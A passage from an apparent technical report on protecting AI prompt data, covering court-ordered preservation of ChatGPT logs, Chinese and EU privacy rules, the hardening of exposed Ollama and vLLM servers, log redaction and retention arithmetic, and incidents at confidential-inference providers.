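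OpenAI asked Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, to overturn the order, but he refused on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people who delete chats probably have other reasons, but the order covered their chats too.

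The duty to keep new data lasted 136 days. The two sides agreed to end it in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI could resume normal deletion as of 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to the web domains listed in the agreement's appendix, mostly news sites, wherever the users are.

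OpenAI said the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. The April chats were presumably still in their 30-day deletion period when the order arrived. The agreement sets no date for deleting this data. OpenAI may therefore still hold prompts from a company outside Europe that used the ordinary API that summer and expected deletion after 30 days.

Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan conclude in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company that can only pause deletion everywhere would have to keep far more data than a narrow order required.

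### From keeping chats to handing them over

The publishers first requested a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. It later proposed to search those itself and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), Stein found that Wang had properly balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats.

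Removing the details proved difficult. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, say that OpenAI's first version contained over 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. They quote Wang as calling the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. A company that masks its own prompt logs also has to remove sensitive details without making the logs unusable.

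In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases and quotes the order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the chats predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. OpenAI had argued that the 78 million weren't new data because they were copies of conversations from the same source as the sample, but Wang still ordered the company to produce them. A company that copies its logs for testing may have to produce the copies as well as the originals.

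OpenAI then used the chats as evidence in its own defence. In September 2026, all sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of articles in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI cites this as proof that copying is rare.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for, among other things, continuing to delete chats after the order of May 2025. They allege that these deletions forced the company to replace over a million of the selected conversations, about 5% of the sample. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using that sample, let the jury hear that it destroyed evidence, and make it pay some of their legal costs. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were attacking routine practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against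 News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

The request for sanctions was still pending in September. As of 2 November, the publishers were also waiting for Stein to decide whether OpenAI's copying was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein has since set a timetable for further arguments about ChatGPT's answers, with the last filing due on 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

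### A Chinese rule written for prompts

China regulates stored prompts more directly than the EU does. Article 11 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires service providers to protect users' inputs and usage records. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share inputs that could identify a user. Users can ask to see, correct or delete their information.

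Because it uses the word "unlawfully", Article 11 depends largely on other laws, and it sets no retention period. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, although these logs need not contain prompts. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in China, so they would not normally cover a company's internal assistant, whereas the GDPR covers personal data in both internal and public systems.

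### Penalties for leaked chats

The best-known fine connected with leaked chats no longer stands. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly because OpenAI had not reported this breach to it. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the other grounds, which included training without an established legal basis and a lack of age checks, so the total doesn't show how much of the fine was for the failure to report.

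The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court found that the Italian authority had no power to judge OpenAI, but the court did not clear the company of the violations. The judgment therefore does not imply that a company can leave a similar leak unreported.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts this as Europe's only GDPR fine over generative AI. That seems to omit the same authority's €5 million fine in 2025 against the company behind the Replika chatbot, though that case concerned the company's legal basis for processing data and its age checks rather than a leak. South Korea's regulator also fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) for reporting the March 2023 incident late. That fine concerned subscribers' account and payment details, not their chats.

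Under the GDPR, a company can also owe compensation to people whose data leaked. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse after a breach can count as damage, so someone whose medical details were in a leaked prompt might have a claim before anyone misused those details. They would still have to prove the harm.

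## How can an organisation stop its AI servers from being exposed?

An organisation can prevent most accidental exposure by letting each AI server accept connections only from the machine it runs on or a private network, and by requiring a login on any server that must be reachable more widely. The security team first needs an inventory of the organisation's AI servers, because it can't protect servers it doesn't know about. Controls such as expiring keys and spending caps reduce the damage if someone still gets in.

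A report described in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) found that published flaws and hacking campaigns had little effect on how much important infrastructure was left online.

### Finding the servers

An employee can rent a GPU machine (one with the graphics chips that run large models) on a company card and have a model running the same afternoon. No single record will show all of these machines.

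The most direct way for a company to find exposed AI servers is to scan its own addresses from outside its network. The scan should cover all ports, because more than a quarter of the Ollama instances Censys found were not on the default port. It should also request each of the company's domain names, since a reverse proxy may return nothing useful to a request that uses only the IP address. The scan should include IPv6 addresses, which the company can list from its routers and cloud accounts. Xie and colleagues found that 2.5% of the devices in their IPv6 survey exposed at least one of the services they tested for.

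Cloud inventories list the machines in the company's accounts, including those with GPUs or public addresses, but not machines that employees rented elsewhere. Expense data can reveal those rentals through payments to hosting companies, though perhaps a month late.

An organisation can use network records to find an exposed server within minutes. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* describes a rule that checks every five minutes whether Ollama has accepted a connection from an outside address. The rule needs monitoring software on the machine itself, so it works on a managed laptop but not on a rented server that nobody registered. Elastic rates the alert as medium severity, whereas insecurestack notes that the security company Tenable gives open Ollama servers the maximum score of 10. A team that reads only critical alerts could therefore miss an exposed server if it relies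 on Elastic's rating.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, advised large organisations in July 2026 to identify their internet-facing services daily and remove any they don't need. If servers appear at random times, a daily check finds them after 12 hours on average, a weekly check after three and a half days and a quarterly check after about 45 days. Scanners reached some decoy servers within hours, so even a daily check will often be too late to prevent the first visit.

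### Closing the network path

Binding a server to 127.0.0.1 prevents other machines from connecting to it directly. If colleagues need access, the operator can bind the server to a private address and have them connect through a VPN, an encrypted link that admits only approved users or devices. If the server runs in Docker, the operator also has to specify the local or private address when publishing the port. A firewall outside the machine, such as the one in a cloud provider's control panel, is a useful second barrier because Docker can't change its rules.

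Binding the main port is not enough to protect a vLLM server. According to vLLM, PyTorch, the machine-learning library it uses to coordinate its processes, can open another port on all network interfaces, even when the model runs on a single machine. vLLM's documentation recommends a firewall that blocks every incoming connection except those to the main port. When a model runs across several machines, they need an isolated network, because the traffic between them is unencrypted and PyTorch accepts connections from anywhere. This isolation would also keep outsiders away from internal ports with flaws like those Oligo found.

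The devices that guard the network also need updates. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists SonicWall, which makes firewalls and VPN devices, alongside LiteLLM among the products under active attack.

An operator can test the result by trying to open the server from a phone with its Wi-Fi and VPN switched off.

### Which requests need a key?

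According to Ollama's *Authentication*, its API keys give access to the company's cloud service. They don't protect an operator's own server. If the operator has signed in to the cloud service, the local server automatically authenticates requests for cloud models. A stranger who finds that server exposed may therefore be able to run cloud models on the operator's account.

vLLM's partial key covers paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference, and a few similar ones.

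| Function of a vLLM server | Does the API key protect it? |
|---|---|
| Chat, text completion and embeddings under /v1 | Yes |
| The same inference functions under /invocations | No |
| Scoring under /v1/score | Yes |
| Scoring under /score | No |
| Pausing the server or updating the model's weights | No |
| The optional gRPC interface, on a separate port | No; it has no authentication at all |

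The documentation also lists one path, /inference/v1/generate, both as protected by the key and as a way to bypass it, so an operator who relies on the key should test every path on the installed version.

Other suppliers also describe keys as partial protection. Red Hat calls its key "basic protection". Intel's model server offers a key for generative endpoints, but OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* recommends putting the server behind a reverse proxy that handles encryption and user authorisation.

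The proxy should allow requests only to a short list of paths. The contract assistant might need only one path for chat and another for embeddings. For Ollama, the list should exclude the paths for downloading, creating, uploading and deleting models, since an administrator can do these tasks on the machine itself. A list of forbidden paths would be weaker, because an update or a plugin can add a new path that isn't on the list.

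A gateway such as LiteLLM can help by issuing virtual keys for a vLLM server, so developers never need direct access to it. But the gateway in LiteLLM's example listens on all network interfaces, so an operator who copies the example has to protect the gateway's port as well.

### Limiting what the server can reach

An inference server that already has its models needs few outgoing connections, so an organisation can allow it to connect only to named destinations. This restriction hinders intruders, who usually need at least one outgoing connection. The Bleeding Llama attack used Ollama's upload command to send stolen memory to the attacker's machine. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers exploiting LiteLLM gateways to collect credentials and mine cryptocurrency, and mining software normally has to contact an outside server to get work. The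 restriction would block these connections unless the intruder found a way to use a permitted destination.

The server's connections to internal systems need limits too. vLLM can fetch an image from a link in a prompt, so without restrictions a user could give it the address of a private company system. An obvious target is the metadata service that cloud machines often have, an internal address from which programs can obtain the machine's credentials. One vLLM setting restricts fetching to chosen domains, and another stops those domains from redirecting the server elsewhere.

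Tools that run code are riskier still, because a malicious document can influence the code a model writes. vLLM's optional Python tool runs code in a Docker container, but by default the container may be able to reach the office network and the metadata service. A safer container has no network access, no credentials and no access to the Docker socket. If a task needs one outside service, the operator can allow only that connection.

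### Keys that expire and budgets that stop

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends credentials that expire when a job is done. If the heavily used key in the Wiz case had expired after 12 hours, the thieves could still have tested it, but it would have stopped working days before the bulk traffic began. But an intruder who stays on the server can copy each new key, so expiry works best against someone who steals a key and leaves. Ollama's cloud keys currently don't expire, so their owners have to revoke them.

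Each key should also grant as little access as possible. A key limited to one model in one region would have prevented the thieves from spreading their calls across Amazon's regions. Operators should check where their software copies keys. When vLLM uses one of its Ray components to run a model across several machines, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the other machines. A cloud storage key meant for one machine can therefore end up on every machine in the cluster. Operators can list variables that vLLM must not copy, or keep credentials out of environment variables.

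A spending cap limits the loss only if it blocks further requests. Many cloud budgets only send an email, which may go unread overnight or at the weekend. But a hard cap can leave employees without a model if a busy day or a thief uses up the budget. Giving each application its own key and budget at least keeps the other applications running when one reaches its cap.

### How quickly should operators install updates?

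Attackers have exploited several recent flaws in AI software within days of disclosure. They exploited the second Langflow flaw after about 20 hours. According to Sysdig, they exploited a flaw in LMDeploy, a lesser-known inference server, after 12 hours and 31 minutes. SC Media reports that attackers exploited a LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours, and cites a Sysdig researcher who put the average time to exploitation at 23 days for vulnerabilities in 2025.

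The LMDeploy figure depends on which publication date is used. Sysdig counts from 21 April 2026, when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main listing, but the project had published it in its own repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the first recorded attack. If a fix was available from the start, a company that followed the repository and updated within three days would have been patched about 12 hours before that attack.

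These three cases show that an AI tool's obscurity is poor protection. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Sysdig says attackers act within hours regardless of how widely a tool is used, and that they can have a model write the attack from a detailed advisory. All three cases come from Sysdig and include only flaws that were attacked, so they don't show how soon attackers exploit a typical flaw.

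CISA (2026) changed the rules for US federal agencies in June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* gives a deadline of three days for certain flaws. The deadline depends on four questions, which Inside Privacy sets out:

- Is the vulnerable system exposed to the public?
- Do attackers already exploit the flaw?
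- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Would it give them partial or total control?

Patching within three days is hard for most companies and would still have been too slow for the Langflow and LiteLLM flaws. When an exposed AI server has a serious flaw, it is safer to block outside access within hours and install the update afterwards. In its July guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate asks boards to accept brief outages for this reason.

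Updating quickly conflicts with waiting a few days before installing new releases, a delay that would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. A reasonable compromise is to pin exact package versions and wait before installing ordinary releases, but have someone approve urgent security fixes by hand. The same policy has to cover the packages that the main program depends on. CISA's September additions included Starlette, a web framework used by many Python AI servers, and an operator who tracks only the server's own version could miss a flaw in Starlette.

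### A server published by mistake

Suppose four analysts rent a GPU server from a hosting company to try out the contract assistant. On Friday afternoon, one of them starts an old version of Ollama in a container, using a copied command that publishes its port on all of the server's network addresses. The container's settings include a company key for a commercial model that the analysts use for difficult questions.

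A scanner finds the server over the weekend. On Monday, an intruder uses Bleeding Llama to copy the key and some contract clauses from the server's memory. The following weekend, the intruder makes 720,000 calls with the key, at the $23,400 cost calculated earlier for short prompts.

| Stage | Control that could have stopped it | Control that could have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts rent a server without telling anyone | An approved server they could use the same day | A check of card payments |
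| The port opens to the internet | Publishing it on 127.0.0.1 or a private address | A daily outside scan, if the company knew the address |
| Strangers use the models | A proxy with a login | A proxy that limits how fast anyone sends requests |
| An intruder copies the server's memory | An up-to-date version of Ollama, or a block on uploads to unknown addresses | Keeping the company's key off the server |
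| The thief runs up a bill | A key that expired within days | A hard spending cap |

The company's inventory would probably have missed this server. The server's address belongs to the hosting provider, so a scan of the company's own addresses would not find it. The company's cloud accounts have no record of it either, and the card statement might arrive after the key had been stolen and used. Specifying a local address in the Docker command would have prevented everything that followed, but only the analysts could have done this.

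Even without knowing the server existed, the company could have limited the bill to $500 by giving staff only virtual keys with the monthly budget from the earlier gateway example. A budget would not have protected the contract clauses.

### What official guidance recommends

CISA's directive is binding on US federal civilian agencies, while the Australian guidance is advice. CISA requires agencies to tag their public systems, confirm their exposed addresses every quarter and let CISA scan them. For some flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the update, since updating doesn't remove an intruder.

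CISA lets agencies defer low-risk flaws so that they can concentrate on the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate instead wants rapid fixes for flaws of every severity in internet-facing services, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The Australian rule is probably manageable for a company with few public servers. A company with thousands would have to prioritise anyway, and under either agency's approach an exposed AI gateway would be among the first things to fix.

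The six agencies' guide to AI agents is broader. It recommends keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and keeping a list of approved tools and versions. It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Reading customers' invoices would probably not meet that standard, and many companies already use agents for more than this.

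NIST, the US standards agency, has less to offer so far. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft published in December 2025, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists comments on it as still under review. A separate project will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to language models and agents. As of October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, a different use. A September executive order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in both projects' names, so searches for the old names may miss newer pages.

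The six agencies' guide doesn't estimate how much each practice reduces attacks. Decoys show how soon attacks begin, which supports fast updating but doesn't show how many breaches updating prevents. The case for isolation, expiring keys and limits on outgoing traffic rests on expert judgement and on attacks, like the one on Wiz's customers, where it is clear which step each control would have blocked. That is a good enough reason to use these controls, but it does little to help a company with a small budget choose between them.

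### Should developers ship safer defaults?

Requiring a login by default has the strongest measured support. In the Intruder scan, this kept nearly all the Open WebUI instances closed to strangers. A login protects less if every copy of the software has the same default password, as with the LiteLLM gateways that still accepted the default master key. Generating a random key when the software first starts would avoid that.

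Safe defaults also inconvenience users. As centron explains, connecting to a newly installed Ollama server from a second computer produces an error. Most people will search for the setting that removes the error, and the first answer they find may not mention a login. A compulsory key would also break existing programs that connect to Ollama without one, and would be a nuisance to someone who uses a model only on their own laptop.

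Ollama's developers could avoid most of that inconvenience by requiring a key only when the server accepts connections from other machines. Laptop users would notice no change, and operators with an authenticating proxy could switch the requirement off. Redis, a widely used database, has had a similar safeguard since 2016. It refuses connections from other machines unless someone has set a password or chosen an address. Some operators would disable the requirement without thinking, but they would at least have to take a second step before exposing the server.

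insecurestack puts the immediate responsibility on hosting companies, which promote self-hosted models with tutorials and one-click templates but say little about security. A template that closed the model's port to the internet would protect customers who never read the documentation. It wouldn't help those who set up a plain rented machine and copy a command from elsewhere, so a safer default in Ollama itself would probably prevent more exposures.

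## Which logging and retention practices limit what a leak gives away?

A company that closes every port can still leak its prompts through a careless supplier or a stolen password. How much the leak exposes depends on how much text the company recorded, how well it removed secrets, and how soon it deleted the rest. Each of these practices has a drawback, usually for the engineers who have to fix the company's AI assistant.

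### Counting live secrets

A live secret is one that still works. The number in a log is roughly

r × p × (1 − q) × min(T, L)

Here r is the number of requests logged per day, and p is the share that contain a live secret, counting each secret once. The recall of redaction (masking sensitive text), q, is the share of secrets that the software catches before it writes the log. T is the retention period in days, and L is how many days a secret stays valid after it enters the log. The last term is the smaller of T and L.

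Suppose a company logs 100,000 requests a day, 0.1% of them contain a live secret, redaction catches 90% of these secrets, and secrets last 90 days. Then 100 secrets arrive each day and redaction misses 10. Suppose also that 5% of requests contain a customer's details and that redaction catches 70% of those. Then 1,500 requests a day are logged with customer details still in them.

| Retention period | Live secrets | Requests with a customer's details |
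|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 900 | 547,500 |
| 90 days | 900 | 135,000 |
| 30 days | 300 | 45,000 |
| 7 days | 70 | 10,500 |

Cutting log retention from a year to 90 days removes three quarters of the personal data but no live secrets, because secrets older than 90 days have already expired. A customer's medical history stays sensitive however old it is, so each day cut from the retention period reduces the personal data a leak can expose.

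Shorter-lived keys also help. If every key expired after a day, the log would hold about 10 live secrets whether the company kept it for a week or a year. But a company can't set when a customer's password expires.

These inputs are assumptions. The nearest measurement is that 0.46% of security testers' sessions contained a recognisable credential, but a session can include many requests. The formula also assumes that the thief copies the log once. An intruder who reads requests as they arrive, before redaction, gets 100 live secrets a day regardless of the retention period.

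### Recording events without the text

By default, a company can log details about each request without its text, such as the time, the application, the provider, the token counts, the system prompt version and the reference numbers of any retrieved documents. These are enough to notice rising costs or a failing provider. The company can keep this log for a year with little risk, which would also meet the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for high-risk systems.

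Engineers can then store text only for requests that fail. If 2% fail, r drops to 2,000 and the 30-day log holds 6 live secrets instead of 300. The reduction is probably smaller in practice, because people tend to paste in a settings file when something isn't working. If failed requests were five times as likely to contain a secret, the log would hold 30.

The main drawback is that the application usually counts a wrong answer as a success, so it wouldn't save the text. A button for reporting bad answers partly solves this, since the application can save the conversation when an employee presses it.

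Event logs need checking too, because software sometimes writes a key into an error message or a web address. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), about a break-in at a company that sells private inference, mentions two customers whose API keys had ended up in logs. Phala's *Secure AI Development with Confidential Computing* attributes one kind of key leak to debug logging left on in production.

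### Sampling whole conversations

A company can also keep the text of only a random 1% of conversations, which would reduce the number of live secrets in the 30-day log from 300 to 3.

The software has to sample whole conversations rather than individual requests. In the earlier coding agent example, reading a settings file once put the same password into 36 requests. If the software kept each request with a 1% chance, it would have a 30% chance of keeping at least one of the 36, compared with 1% if it sampled by conversation.

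Sampling often misses rare faults. If a fault affects ten conversations a day, a 1% sample catches one about every ten days and has a 5% chance of catching none in a month. Some tracing tools can wait until a request has finished and save it only if something went wrong. This finds rare faults sooner, but only those the software can recognise.

### Redacting before writing

A redaction filter's precision is the share of the items it flags that are actually secrets. Low precision means the filter masks text that engineers need, while low recall means it leaves secrets in the log.

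Pattern searches are the fastest filters, but operators should check which patterns their tool includes. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, does not support some types of data, including API keys, street addresses and organisation names. A company that uses Presidio without adding its own patterns could be leaving API keys in its logs.

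Other filters test how random a string looks. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A string of identical characters scores 0 bits, and a random 40-character key usually scores more than 4. Passwords that people make up don't stand out this way. For example, the password "Rover2019" scores 3.17, less than the ordinary word "blacksmith" at 3.32.

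Entropy and digit frequency were the two most useful features for the classifier in *WildCode Revisited*. However, the paper's examples of real secrets included UUIDs and hex digests, which software also uses for ordinary record numbers and file fingerprints. A filter trained on such examples might mask the reference numbers an engineer needs to trace a request between systems.

Language models can find secrets that have no fixed format, such as a sentence giving the username and password for a code repository. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of sensitive comments in the source files of research papers, tested 25 models on 300 synthetic snippets. The researchers also tried TruffleHog, a popular secret scanner, which found only four true credentials and raised many false alarms. TruffleHog might do better on a log full of standard keys.

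The researchers put the cost of reading 224 million tokens at $15.68 with Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model, and over $280 with GPT-5. If the company's requests average 4,000 tokens, it logs 400 million tokens a day. Checking every request would then cost about $28 a day with Qwen or $500 with GPT-5, plus the cost of the model's output. Checking a 2% sample would cost about 56 cents or $10. The model should run on the company's own machines so that the check doesn't send unredacted prompts to another provider.

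In recent studies, detectors found well under 90% of personal data. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) introduces a detector that found 72% of personal details in legal text and 68% in medical text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 64% to 67% in the same tests, but only about a quarter of its detections were correct. The most precise detector was right about half the time and found only 31%. A larger model isn't necessarily better. In *RedactionBench* (2026), the best small language model scored 0.45 on a combined measure of accuracy, while an even smaller model based on BERT, an older design, scored 0.58.

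Those figures don't apply to credentials, which are often easier to recognise than a name in a medical note. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a more relevant test, on code files in which each possible credential is labelled as real or not. Testers can use the placeholders in such files to measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. A company could label a few hundred of its own logged requests in the same way before relying on a figure like 90%.

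If recall were 70%, the 30-day log would hold 900 live secrets and the 7-day log 210. A week of logs with a mediocre filter would therefore hold fewer secrets than the 300 in a month of logs with a good one. A company with time for only one change should probably shorten retention, because deletion also removes the secrets that no filter recognises.

Redaction is harder when a secret is repeated, because a filter that reads context may catch a password in one request and miss it in the next. If the filter had an independent 90% chance of catching each of the 36 copies, at least one would get through 98% of the time. In practice the risk is lower, because a filter tends to repeat its successes and its mistakes. An easy way to reduce it further is to mask the exact string throughout the conversation once the filter has found the secret.

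Redaction can also make a log useless. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) therefore compares pattern searches, Presidio and two combinations of methods on both how much personal data gets through and how many business terms survive. In its example, a tool that summarises CVs has to keep job titles and skills. With the contract assistant, a filter that gave every customer the same label would hide that the billing system had returned another customer's invoices. Substitute names, the approach in *SurrogateShield*, would keep this visible if each customer always got the same substitute.

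### Separate logs with separate periods

A company with a single retention period keeps all its records until no user needs any of them. It can avoid this by dividing the records into groups with separate retention periods. The table uses the original assumptions, including 90% recall.

| Log | Contents | Period | Live secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Facts about every request, without text | 1 year | Almost none |
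| Recent text | Redacted text of every request | 7 days | 70 |
| Debugging sample | Redacted text of 2% of conversations | 30 days | 6 |

The three logs together hold at most 76 live secrets, compared with 900 if the company kept all the text for a year. Nearly all of the 76 are in the seven-day log, so a company that can manage with the debugging sample alone would hold about 6.

More logs mean more deletion jobs, and a job that fails silently can leave text in place for months. The logs also need separate logins, so that a thief who steals one administrator's password can't open all three.

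### Backups, traces and test sets

Suppose the company deletes its prompt logs after seven days but keeps nightly backups for a year. The backups contain a year of prompts, so a thief who takes them gets 900 live secrets instead of 70. Keeping the backups of prompt logs for only seven days would reduce this to 140, since the oldest text would be 14 days old.

Encryption with deletable keys handles backups more neatly. The company encrypts each day's text with a separate key and destroys the key after seven days, which makes every copy of that text unreadable, including those in backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues proposed the same technique for embeddings. The technique fails if the keys are in the same backup as the logs, and it doesn't protect text that someone copied in readable form while the key existed. An intruder on the live server can still read the past week's text, because the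 server needs those keys. Accidentally losing a key also destroys a day of logs.

A company could instead encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and honour a deletion request by destroying that key. This suits a database of orders better than a prompt log, where one conversation may mention several customers.

Traces are easier to delete if every system stores the same conversation ID with its copy. One deletion job can then find the copies in the application, the tracing tool and the gateway. Test sets need a different approach because developers want to keep useful cases for years. They can rewrite each case with invented names and amounts, check that it still triggers the fault, and delete the original.

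To check that deletion works, an administrator can send a prompt containing a unique, harmless phrase, wait until the retention period has passed, and search every log, backup and test set for it. The search will miss copies on a provider's servers or a developer's laptop unless it covers those too.

### Limiting who can read the logs

If a service receives 100,000 requests a day, an engineer with permanent access to its 30-day log can read 3 million requests, and so can anyone who steals that engineer's password. Most debugging needs only a few conversations, so the logging system can grant access to one conversation for two hours, after the engineer gives a reason such as a support ticket number. Exporting the whole log should require a second person's approval.

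An employee can invent a reason for reading a conversation, but an auditor can check that reason against the ticket. The system should record who read which conversation and send that record somewhere the readers can't change it. Without such a record, a company may be unable to rule out a theft, as Qdrant found with its user directory. The record should leave out search terms, since these may be customers' names.

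Rules that require approval to open the log cause trouble when the assistant goes down overnight and nobody is awake to give it. An emergency option that opens the log immediately and alerts the security team is better than a shared password that everyone knows about.

### The case for keeping full text

Engineers, abuse teams and investigators all have good reasons to want the full text for longer than a week. The engineers' need is the easiest to meet, because they need the text of requests that went wrong. A failed request or a reported answer can go into the debugging sample for 30 days, though faults that nobody notices for two months will be harder to explain.

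Software can check most prompts for abuse as they arrive, store the verdict, and keep only the text it flags. But some abuse is visible only across many accounts or several weeks, because each prompt looks harmless on its own. An abuse team that deletes unflagged text after seven days will miss some of these cases. A provider that serves strangers has more reason to keep text for detecting abuse than a company whose assistant serves its own staff.

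Investigators have the strongest case for keeping prompts longer, because breaches often come to light late. Together AI's customers learned in November of a breach affecting prompts from June and July. A company that kept prompt text for only a week could not have looked up what it had sent. However, a one-year event log would have shown which applications sent requests to Together AI on the affected days, and the company could then have replaced every credential those applications could reach. It would have replaced more credentials than necessary, but it wouldn't have needed to keep five months of prompts.

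The filter can record a fingerprint of each secret it masks, along with the date and the provider. The fingerprint should be a keyed hash, a code calculated from the secret and a separate key, because a thief could work out a simple password from an ordinary hash by trying likely guesses. After a leak at a provider, the company could compare the recorded fingerprints with those of its current passwords to see which passwords it had sent. The fingerprints don't help with secrets the filter missed.

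Once a company discovers a leak, it should pause deletion of the affected logs. It may need them to work out whose data the thief has, and it has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority under the GDPR.

### The provider's copy

If the company filters only its own log, the provider still has the original prompts. A provider that keeps them for 30 days holds 100 × 30 = 3,000 of the company's live secrets, ten times as many as the company's own filtered 30-day log. Redacting prompts before sending them would reduce the provider's total to 300. Removing a password rarely makes the answer worse, but a translated letter needs its names, so the company may have to put some details back into the response.

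Zero data retention (ZDR) lowers T at the provider to almost nothing if every company that handles the request honours it. Dragos advises buying directly from a provider or choosing which providers a router can use, which makes it more likely that they all will. However, an assistant restricted to a few providers will stop working if all of them are down.

Developers can include OpenRouter's privacy settings in each request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, but if they forget to do so in one application, that application gets the weaker default. A company can prevent this by having its own gateway add the settings to every request.

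If a company hosts a model itself, no provider has a copy of the data. The same article describes rules for staff of Taiwan's Executive Yuan and its agencies. They may not give confidential or personal information to generative AI, but they may use closed models on their own premises, depending on how the information is classified and once someone has confirmed that the environment is secure. A company could keep a local model for its most sensitive work. Choosing the model by application is more reliable than having software judge each prompt, because that software would make the same mistakes as a redaction filter. The contract assistant, for example, could always use the local model, although the company would have to secure the model's server itself.

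### Inference in protected hardware

Some providers run models in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the provider's own administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two guarantees behind this "confidential inference". The hardware isolates the processing and memory, and it can also prove which software is running, which is known as attestation. In outline, it works like this:

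1. The protected machine starts, and the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The customer's program sends a random number, and the hardware returns a signed certificate containing that number and the fingerprint.
3. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published source code.
4. If they match, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it.

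A customer can then verify a promise of zero data retention by checking in the published code whether the server stores prompts.

Phala sells only this kind of inference, and OpenRouter lists its November 2026 incident report among the notices that followed the Dragos findings. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode and that the attackers also broke in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

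The hardware therefore didn't fail, but customers who chose Phala for its protection didn't get it on that server. A program that checked the certificate itself, and refused to send a prompt without a valid one, might have detected the problem. Probably few customers ran such a check, because most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, at 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. Miller adds that an open-source developer, Steve Phillips, had previously reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software in a bypass mode. Citing a social media post, Miller says the three providers OpenRouter removed were apparently Phala, Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud, but OpenRouter has not confirmed this.

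Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a separate incident in June, in which a flaw in the company's cloud management interface let an attacker add a start-up script to some customers' protected machines. The script may have read environment variables after the machines decrypted them, so Phala told affected customers to replace the machines and the secrets.

At NEAR AI, the flaw was in software inside the protected environment. An attacker used it to run code on a server running SGLang, the inference software that Orca had criticised for its unsafe use of pickle. On 8 November, the attacker could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. Miller writes that NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect SGLang's administrative functions, and that a second flaw in its proxy let an outsider reach them. NEAR AI publishes its code for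 anyone to inspect, but this didn't prevent the attack. teemoon, a company that reviews the code, had pointed out the missing password in August but missed the flaws that made it exploitable.

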